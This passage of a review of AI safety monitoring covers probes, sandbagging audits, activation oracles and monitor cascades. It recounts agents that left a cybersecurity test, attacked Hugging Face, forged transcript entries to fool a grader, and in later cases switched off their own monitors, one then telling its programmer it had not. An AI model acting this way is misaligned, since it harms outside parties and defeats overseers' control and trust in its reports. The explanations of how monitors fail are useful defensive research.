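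One safeguard is to train a much simpler classifier on the same examples and compare it with the probe. In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared language-model monitors with probes and with classifiers that only count distinctive words. The probes and word counters beat the language models on six of nine tasks, though they had the advantage of being trained on data for each task. If a word counter does as well as a probe, the probe's success is weak evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary.

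Activations also contain less secret information than the phrase "reading the model's mind" suggests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model computes its activations from the text it has received. For a monitor with all of that text and unlimited computing power, the activations would add nothing:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

In this formula, O is everything the model has read, A is its activations, Y is the behaviour the monitor is meant to predict, and I is the information that A adds about Y once O is known. Real monitors have limited computing power, so a probe can still help by using computation the model has already done. But a successful probe does not prove that the model has a hidden intention, or that it "knows" it is cheating in the way a person would.

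### Turning scores into alarms

A probe with a high AUROC usually ranks bad cases above good ones, but it can still be useless at the thresholds that keep false alarms few enough for an operator to handle.

In a hypothetical test with 100 harmless runs and ten bad ones, eight of the harmless runs score higher than every bad run, and the other 92 score lower than every bad run. The AUROC is 0.92. If the operator can tolerate alarms on only 5% of harmless runs, the threshold has to be above all the bad runs' scores, and the monitor catches none of them. If the operator can tolerate 10%, the threshold can be set just below the bad runs' scores, and the monitor catches all ten.

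Gao, of Alibaba Cloud, found a similar result in an October 2026 study of four kinds of monitoring. In one, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, encountered a prompt injection in the result of a tool call. The monitor had to predict from the agent's activations whether the agent would obey the injection. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 when Gao scored each attempt separately. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

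This was partly because each case consisted of ten attempts, and one false alarm in any of them counted against the case. If each harmless attempt has a false-alarm rate of p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, this is 40% for ten attempts and 64% for twenty. The same arithmetic applies when a probe checks every step of a long agent run. Errors on neighbouring steps are probably correlated, which would lower the total, but an operator still has to set the threshold for whole runs rather than single steps.

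The threshold also has to work on new data. For two other monitors in the prompt-injection test, Gao chose thresholds that should have limited false alarms to 10% of cases, but the actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a rate as far off as 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time. The tasks used to set the threshold evidently differed from the test tasks.

Setting a strict threshold requires many harmless examples. If an operator uses the highest score among m independent harmless runs as the threshold, the chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the operator needs at least 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The same confidence for a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs. Gao's test on agents that use business software had only 23 harmless examples, which were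 too few to set a reliable threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms.

Probes did better on two simpler tasks, recognising prompts about high-stakes situations and predicting whether a model would refuse a request. Monitors that combined activations with text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. They detected 64% and 72% of cases when false alarms were limited to 5%, and 74% and 78% when the limit was 10%. Saving the activations caused no measurable delay for single requests and a 0.067% delay when the model handled eight at once.

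Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general. The agent tests used one layer of one small model, and the prompt-injection test fell two cases short of the minimum Gao set in advance. The ten-attempt cases were also a stress test, so an agent that tries each task once would produce different rates. But the study is a good reason to ask probe developers for the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, measured on whole tasks.

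### The sandbagging exercise

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. It is hard for other monitors to detect, because a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer can produce the same text as a model that doesn't know the right one. In December 2025, UK AISI published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether investigators could tell the two kinds of model apart. A red team of researchers prepared five models, and a blue team had to find which ones were sandbagging.

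The red team prepared five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that these two could still do well. The other three performed normally. The red team could add harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to any of the five to cause false alarms.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models. Declaring every model innocent would have classified three correctly. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two models correctly.

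The probes did better than the blue team's overall result suggests. They correctly flagged deception in one sandbagger on many different tests, and Taylor and colleagues judged them much more effective than the text-only methods. However, the harmless quirks also triggered them. The blue team had trouble interpreting the scores and checking them against suitable examples of honest behaviour, and it relied more on transcripts, which proved misleading.

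The most effective method was training rather than monitoring. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so the method was better for removing sandbagging than for proving it.

The exercise involved ten models across a practice game and the final one, and only one blue team, so it cannot provide a detection rate. The models may also have been unusually difficult for probes. The red team trained them directly to perform poorly, so they may have had no clear representation of themselves as sandbagging, leaving a deception probe little to detect. A model that decided for itself to hide an ability might be easier to catch, or it might resist the investigation more actively.

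### From staged misconduct to the real kind

Every probe in this section relies on the assumption that misconduct staged for training produces activations similar to those of real misconduct. Researchers have to make this assumption because they have so few real examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe the problem as having thousands of good examples and only a handful of bad ones. In their tests on spam and dishonesty, training on many good examples generally worked better than discarding most of them to balance the two groups. Developers still need some real examples of misconduct to use this method.

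Introspection tools that learn from a clean copy of an operating system make a similar assumption, which is why Jain and colleagues considered the strong semantic gap unsolved. The problem is in some ways worse for probes. The memory-analysis tools train on the same kind of record they later look for, but a probe may train on a model that was told to misbehave and then have to recognise a model that misbehaves without being told to.

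A probe's weights also apply to only one model's activations, which further training can shift. *hacktrace* notes that earlier studies raise doubts about how well probes trained on other models' behaviour generalise as an agent changes. However, Guannan Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, reports building a monitor on an early version of a coding model without any model-generated examples of reward hacking. When later training made the model hack more often, the unchanged monitor still detected the hacking and located it within the response. That monitor tracks how activations change over a response, so the result may not apply to an ordinary linear probe.

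In experiments, models have also learned during training to defeat probes. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in a realistic coding environment, and Wong and colleagues observed it with a probe based on Gemini's.

### Activation oracles and the trusted copy

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An activation oracle gives answers in words to questions about another model's activations, so an investigator can ask about a kind of misconduct that nobody has built a probe for.

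Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make an oracle by giving a copy of the model a small set of extra weights and training those. The investigator's question contains placeholder tokens, and the oracle adds the activations under investigation to its own at those positions:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation and v is the one from the model under investigation. The formula rescales v to the same size as h, so that activations from different layers have a comparable effect.

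The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about instructions the model received, such as what tone to adopt. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicts the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours of processing on one high-end GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer type of GPU for one with 70 billion.

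Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. In another, models followed a hidden instruction in their prompt, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles had never trained on activations from a model with a secret, so these results show that they can generalise. But the oracle was wrong about the secret word roughly four times out of five, so an investigator could use its answers as leads but not as proof.

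An oracle starts as a copy of the original model and reads activations from a version that someone has since altered. It resembles Fu and Lin's VMST, which used a trusted copy of Linux to interpret a suspect machine's memory. Both methods fail if the suspect system no longer uses its activations or memory in a way the trusted copy can interpret.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. The process-listing program that VMST ran follows fixed rules, and Fu and Lin could check its output against a list made inside the machine. An oracle's answer is a guess by a language model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. Such an answer might be correct, but the investigator could have learned the same thing by reading the transcript. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In *A Model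 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in real use, and they put the options in both orders to cancel out any preference for the one mentioned last.

An activation oracle is a copy of a model, so it may share that model's faults. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* compares oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from the original model or from a version trained to hide a word. The blind spots it reports suggest that investigators should be careful about training an oracle on activations from the model they suspect. Using the original model instead avoids this problem if the misconduct came from later training, but not if the original already had the fault.

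## The Hugging Face breach: when agents can alter the record

A monitor designed to read the most informative evidence can still fail if an agent has altered that evidence or if nobody has switched the monitor on. Both problems arose in July 2026, when OpenAI agents left the closed environment where they were taking a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

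OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's longer technical report on the breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of its tasks are probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and agents that got stuck began looking for other ways to pass. The two reports give this sequence:

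- **May:** During training, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late in the month.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alarm about activity on the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
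- **July 4 to 7:** The agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service, which also cleared the message board, and resumed testing.
- **July 8:** Agents regained access to the internet and set up a new message board.
- **July 10 to 13:** Agents found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.
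- **July 16 to 21:** Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents, and it connected them to the break-in the next day. It announced this publicly on July 21.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. It shut down the research model and paused some training of new models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

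The agents gained nothing on the test by attacking Hugging Face. They had soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the programs. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. The mistaken belief about the grader also gave agents a reason to alter their transcripts.

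### What existed at each layer

| Layer | What was on record | What watched it live | What METR could read later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Task instructions and the messages agents sent one another | No monitor; OpenAI had turned its cybersecurity classifiers off for the test | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main board |
| Tool calls and their effects | Calls and results in each agent's transcript; network and account activity | A security tool watched the network and accounts, but nothing reviewed the calls | Calls and results in about 1,300 transcripts |
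| Chain of thought | Raw reasoning in the same transcripts | No monitor | Raw reasoning in all of those transcripts |
| Activations | Neither report mentions a record | Neither report mentions a monitor | Nothing |

The alarms OpenAI did receive came from tools that monitored its computers, not from tools that monitored the agents. They could reveal unusual activity on the network, but staff had to work out the cause. Information also got lost between teams. The responders in June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the July outage did not.

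The security tool was at risk by July 19. It raised its alert at 12:03 UTC that day. Less than three hours later, at 14:43, agents were reading stored passwords and keys that included credentials for the tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials.

METR could not examine the research model's internals or send it prompts, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. In principle, someone with access could recompute many of the model's activations by running it on the saved transcripts. Locking the model away was a reasonable safety measure, but it also prevented this analysis.

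Henry (2026) argues in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators therefore had to rely mostly on the system's description of itself. That is fair as a description of the reasoning, but the transcripts also contained tool results, and there were other records outside the transcripts. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence and published a technical reconstruction, which Fortune (2026) reported on. The agents had also broken into Hugging Face, so its records were not entirely out of their reach, but to conceal the attack they would have had to make both companies' records agree.

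METR used a similar comparison to check how complete its own data was. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts to find which agents had sent them. It found the likely sender of 99 messages and the exact action that sent 93 of them. Two messages came from an agent whose transcript had lost the relevant period when its environment reset. That agent later reasoned about seeing messages it did not remember sending. METR estimates its transcripts cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

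### The altered transcripts

METR found clear evidence of altered tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%. In those calls, the recorded command or result differs from the real one. For example, one command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST".

The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one alteration. The share of the whole record that is false must be far smaller, because most transcripts were extremely long and every alteration METR found was a small, obvious test. The 7% also isn't a rate for OpenAI's agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, but METR's transcripts came almost entirely from those that had used the message board, where agents shared methods for altering the record.

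The true figure for the transcripts METR examined is probably higher. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for alterations, and the search missed some that the researchers already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board. An earlier search for deception had missed the altered tool calls entirely. Parts of many transcripts were also missing. A skilful alteration might leave no trace, though METR thinks that if agents had made undetectable alterations, it would also have seen some moderately sophisticated attempts.

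Using GPT-5.6 Sol creates a further problem, because some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The researchers could not have read more than a thousand long transcripts themselves in six days.

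Agents could edit or delete some logs in their own environment, and many did, but the damage was limited because OpenAI recorded the real transcripts by a separate mechanism. METR found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry in those transcripts, but it cannot rule this out, particularly after July 13, when its investigation period ended and agents went on to take over more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

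New entries had less protection, because a tool call's result has to travel from the agent's environment to the transcript, and agents managed to change some results on the way. Storing a log out of an agent's reach can preserve existing entries, but it doesn't ensure that new ones are accurate. The transcripts still had some value because they show the steps agents took to prepare the alterations. As far as METR could tell, the agents also did not alter the record of their reasoning, and one of them wondered whether anyone was logging its thoughts.

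OpenAI's technical report is hard to reconcile with this finding. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to manipulate their records, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read. METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guesses that a grader would have used transcripts like these. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read some other log, but neither report describes one. METR's account is more convincing on this point because it includes a count and specific examples.

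### The alarm that OpenAI's monitor would have raised

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors reading the chain of thought in many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI states that if its "currently deployed" reasoning monitor had been running, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

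This is plausible. OpenAI found that the models wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the grader, and METR quotes an agent that wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope," before deciding to continue. Even a fairly weak monitor could have recognised the problem from reasoning like this.

But the statement is about what would have happened, and OpenAI has published little that would let anyone check it. "Currently deployed" refers to the system in use in late August, which OpenAI had expanded because of the incident. For its investigation, OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour, but it does not say whether the deployed monitor included those improvements. If it did, the claim is partly about how well a monitor recognises an event its designers have already studied.

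OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to attack software, so a monitor would have to distinguish the attacks the test allows from those it does not, across tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI offers customers a monitor that reads reasoning and actions, and its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

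A monitor could have missed the first 36 hours of activity and still have raised an alarm "more than a day" before the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server. Agents posted their first message after the rebuild at 16:01 UTC on July 8, and the leak came about 60 hours later, at 04:38 on July 11. Even an alarm that late would have come nine days before the one on July 19.

An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, staff received an alarm and identified the agents responsible, but let the evaluation continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

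A monitor of tool calls might also have worked. OpenAI has an auto-review system, in which a second model checks certain actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI reported that in preliminary tests on some of the transcripts from the incident, this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. METR did not check either claim, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope of its investigation and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

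### Agents that switched monitoring off

On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, both from internal coding work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the first was on October 3. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system and had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app. It took this as permission to switch off security alerts. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra was copying code from another project and removed its own monitor. It then told the programmer it had not.

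OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. It did not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to avoid being monitored, and Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also reported that the cause was still unknown. The cause matters a great deal for how OpenAI should train its models, but less for the design of a monitor, because a monitor that an agent has switched off is useless whatever the agent's reason.

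None of these failures depended on which layer a monitor read. In July, the most informative text was recorded, but the monitors that could have read it were not running. Agents apparently could not edit the stored transcripts, but they could influence what went into them. In October, the agents' ordinary coding work gave them access to the settings that controlled the monitoring, so they did not have to break into anything. A developer that replaced a tool-call monitor with a probe but left the probe's on-off setting in the same files would have the same problem.

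An operator could keep those settings where agents cannot change them, and refuse to run an agent unless its monitor is active. Otherwise, the operator could mistake a monitor that an agent has switched off for one that has found nothing wrong, since neither produces alarms. Livewire similarly kept a virtual machine paused until the detector responded.

### Checking claims about monitoring

In November 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed that outsiders verify developers' claims about their monitoring, including what it covers, how capable it is and how far it can be trusted. The Hugging Face incident is a useful example for working out what such checks would involve.

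Coverage would have been the easiest to check. An outsider with a list of every place where OpenAI ran agents, and which monitors ran in each, could have found the gap in the ExploitGym evaluations before July. Checking capability would require a false-alarm rate and test cases that the developer had not used to improve the monitor. OpenAI gives neither to support its claim about the extra day of warning.

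Trust is harder to establish, since an outsider would need to know who can change the monitor's settings and records, and might have to rely on a model to read those records. METR had to rely on a model even though it had far more access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI gave it raw reasoning, interviews with nine researchers and several rounds of additional data. But METR could not query OpenAI's infrastructure directly, and OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

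According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks investigators of such incidents need, among other things, to be able to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR could do neither with the research model behind most of the attack.

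## What a second layer adds to the first

During the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's security tools monitored its network, but nothing monitored its agents' reasoning. Adding a second layer is worthwhile if it catches misconduct that the existing monitor misses or makes monitoring cheaper. A developer can give one monitor the evidence from both layers, or run a separate monitor on each layer and combine the results.

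### Comparing layers on the same cases

Researchers call a monitor black-box if it reads only text and white-box if it also reads activations. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, a 2025 study by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, measures the performance gain from black-box to white-box monitoring. Gao describes this kind of measurement as evaluating internal access relative to a black-box monitor. This comparison is more useful to a developer than a probe's accuracy alone, because an accurate probe may catch only what a text monitor already catches.

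*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 study as evidence that probes do at least as well as black-box monitors on many tasks, but describes the literature as mixed. In one study, for example, access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit the model.

In their own experiments, they compared the two on the same agent runs. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. Then they gave agents ordinary computer tasks and, in some runs, a secret task the user had not asked for. After each tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The suspicion score was the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

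The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions. The gap was much wider when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless steps. At that limit, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3.

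These results favour probes partly because of how the comparison was set up. The text monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, and providers blocked so many requests to the leading closed models that those models could not be tested fairly as monitors. The researchers also set every threshold on the test data, which makes all the detection rates optimistic. They compared probes with text monitors but did not test the two together, so the experiment does not show how much a developer would gain by running both.

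METR's monitors caught far more of GPT-5's hidden tasks when they could read its reasoning as well as its actions. The size of such a gain depends on the tasks. In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in ordinary runs a monitor that read only actions was near chance on one benchmark and did well on another, while a monitor with access to reasoning did well on both.

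### What activations add to the text

Gao argues that activations add no information once a monitor has all the text, but this applies to a single, known model. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied models trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. When two such models deny the same goal, one may be lying while the other tells the truth. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts distinguishes the two, but in one such comparison a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This is compatible with Gao's argument because the two models have different weights, and the transcript doesn't record what a model learned in training.

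Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.908. A much simpler method did about as well, with a median of 0.913. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Both methods need access that an ordinary customer may not have, but the simpler one requires no training data.

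A developer also needs to know whether the monitor must read activations from the original run. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this on up to four open-weight models. Each model chose between two answers after seeing a hint or an injected instruction, without writing any reasoning. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it. Some monitors read the original computation. Others read the activations the same model produced when it processed a changed version of the conversation:

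- a paraphrase of the original request
- the same words packed into a single message
- the same conversation with an extra instruction at the start

The monitors with the original activations had the highest AUROC in every setting, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. For Qwen3-14B on the questions with hints, the scores were 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the repackaged text and 0.88 with the paraphrase. The advantage was often larger on the cases where paraphrasing changed the model's behavior, which were also the hardest for every monitor.

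Oldfield and colleagues found that replaying the exact text through the model worked almost as well as using the live computation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from running the text through the right model, and an operator may not need to save activations as they occur. An investigator with the transcripts and the model could apply an activation monitor long after an incident, but OpenAI had restricted access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The replay experiments used short exchanges with one-word answers, so replay may work less well for an agent that runs for days.

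### Two monitors and a million actions

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A text monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and a probe catches 90%. Each raises a false alarm on 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that both flag a given action is the product of their separate chances of flagging it, and the chance that both miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it.

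An operator who acts only when both monitors raise an alarm catches

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

of the harmful actions, and gets false alarms on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the harmless ones. An operator who acts on an alarm from either monitor misses only the harmful actions that both miss, and so catches

1 − (0.05 × 0.10) = 99.5%

but gets false alarms on 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, of the harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful actions caught, on average | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
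|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both must raise an alarm | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| Either may raise an alarm | 99.5 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Compared with using the text monitor alone, raising an alarm only when both monitors flag loses about ten detections but saves reviewers almost 9,900 false alarms. Raising an alarm when either monitor flags gains 4.5 detections, with about 2,200 extra false alarms for each additional detection. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each only triggers another automatic check, but not if it stops the agent or wakes an engineer.

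The last row also needs a fairer comparison than with the first. An operator willing to accept 19,898 false alarms could lower the text monitor's threshold until it raised that many. The probe is worth adding under this rule only if the pair catches more than the text monitor alone would at that lower threshold.

### Shared blind spots

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose five of the 100 harmful actions look ordinary in all the evidence either monitor receives, like the backdoors that AgentSpy missed because they changed only files the agent was allowed to change. If the text monitor misses only these five, and the probe misses them and five others, accepting an alarm from either monitor catches 95, no more than the text monitor catches alone.

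Partial overlap also does damage. If the monitors miss harmful actions at rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The same formula works for false alarms. Take a moderate correlation of 0.3 for both kinds of error:

| Rule | Caught, independent errors | Caught, ρ = 0.3 | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, ρ = 0.3 |
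|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must raise an alarm | 85.5 | 87.5 | 100 | about 3,070 |
| Either may raise an alarm | 99.5 | 97.5 | 19,898 | about 16,930 |

The strict rule is affected most. Its false alarms increase thirtyfold, and the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 46% to under 3%. This could easily happen in practice, because an unusual but harmless action, such as a security engineer's test of an exploit, may well look suspicious at every layer.

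In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often two classifiers that rate the severity of network traffic were wrong on the same cases. The classifiers had error rates of 19.3% and 19.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. One combined many decision trees and the other looked up similar past cases, but both used the same 30 measurements and the same training data. The study did not involve AI agents, so its figures do not carry over to them, but two monitors that read the same transcript are in a similar position because they share the same input. Storf and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their data filter information that the monitor lacked.

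Choosing monitors from different developers may not help much. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, had 24 open-weight models judge whether 1,375 programs contained a hidden backdoor. Jha models the score that monitor m gives to backdoored program i as

s_m(i) = λ_m d(i) + e_m(i)

Here d(i) is how easy backdoor i is to detect, λ_m is how closely monitor m's score follows d(i), and e_m(i) is the monitor's own error. Two monitors' scores can correlate because the same backdoors are obvious to both or because the monitors share errors. Among competent monitors, the correlation comes mostly from the first cause. The average correlation between scores was about 0.18 among weak monitors and 0.58 among competent ones from different model families.

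Weak monitors look diverse largely because they make different mistakes. As the monitors improved, combining them helped less, and no method of choosing a panel by the correlations between its monitors beat the single best monitor on new data. Panels that mixed model families did not detect measurably more than panels from one family.

Jha also describes an earlier, more encouraging result by Koran and colleagues, who built twelve monitors from one small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Of their varied groups of five, 94.6% beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. The two findings are consistent if combining monitors mostly compensates for the weakness of each one. In Koran and colleagues' work, a group of five did not consistently beat a much stronger single model.

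All of Jha's monitors read the same code, so a backdoor that was hard to see in the code was hard for all of them to detect. A monitor at another layer uses different evidence, so it may easily detect a case that is difficult at the first layer. Jha did not test this, but research on probes gives it some support.

### A cheap reading before a costly one

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak Claude. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with one text classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers' scores, and used less compute. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data, which inflates the results somewhat, but equal weights worked nearly as well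 for the probe and classifier.

Anthropic used this finding in the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, which is a cascade, meaning that a cheap check decides which cases get an expensive one:

1. While Claude writes a reply, a linear probe scores the exchange from activations that Claude has already computed.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues and no other classifier reads it.
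3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a separate classifier, trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores and refuses the request if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the cascade would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. It needed about one-fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's earlier exchange classifier, which read every exchange.

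This cascade resembles the rule that both monitors must raise an alarm, but its probe flags exchanges very readily. Flagging 5.5% of traffic is acceptable because most of the probe's false alarms lead only to a second reading by the classifier. The probe's misses are more serious because exchanges it doesn't flag never reach the classifier, so the cascade can't catch more attacks than the probe flags, however good the classifier is.

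Kramár and colleagues designed a cascade for Gemini that sends a prompt to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. The probe alone clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. When Flash decided about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Another setting cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything and still had a lower error than Flash.

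*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in detecting conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers scored conversations with a probe, sent those closest to its median score to a language model, and averaged the two scores. For the same amount of computation, this worked better than either method alone. It helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. Neither method alone was accurate enough to justify interrupting users. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

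Cascades that combine activations and text are therefore well supported, including by tests on real traffic. But in all three studies, the monitors classify what people ask for or what a conversation is about. The studies do not show that a probe's mistakes would differ as much from a text monitor's when an agent is concealing its own misconduct.

### Disagreement as evidence

An operator can also treat disagreement between monitors as a warning, but it is a weak signal by itself. In the example with a million actions and independent errors, exactly one of the two monitors raises an alarm on 14 of the harmful actions and 19,798 of the harmless ones. Good monitors usually agree about harmful actions, so an operator who investigated only disagreements would miss most of the harmful actions.

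McDonnell and colleagues used disagreement more sensibly. When their classifiers disagreed, the system adopted the more severe rating. In those cases, this removed about 93% of the dangerous mistakes, meaning those that rated traffic as less serious than it was. Of the dangerous mistakes that remained, 90.6% occurred when the classifiers agreed.

That last figure makes disagreement look less useful than it was, because the system had already corrected most of the mistakes that disagreement could reveal. Their results imply that if the system had averaged the two classifiers instead, only about 41% of the dangerous mistakes would have occurred where the two agreed. More worryingly, when the researchers enlarged one of the classifiers, its accuracy rose slightly, but disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of cases and dangerous mistakes rose from 1.83% to 2.18%.

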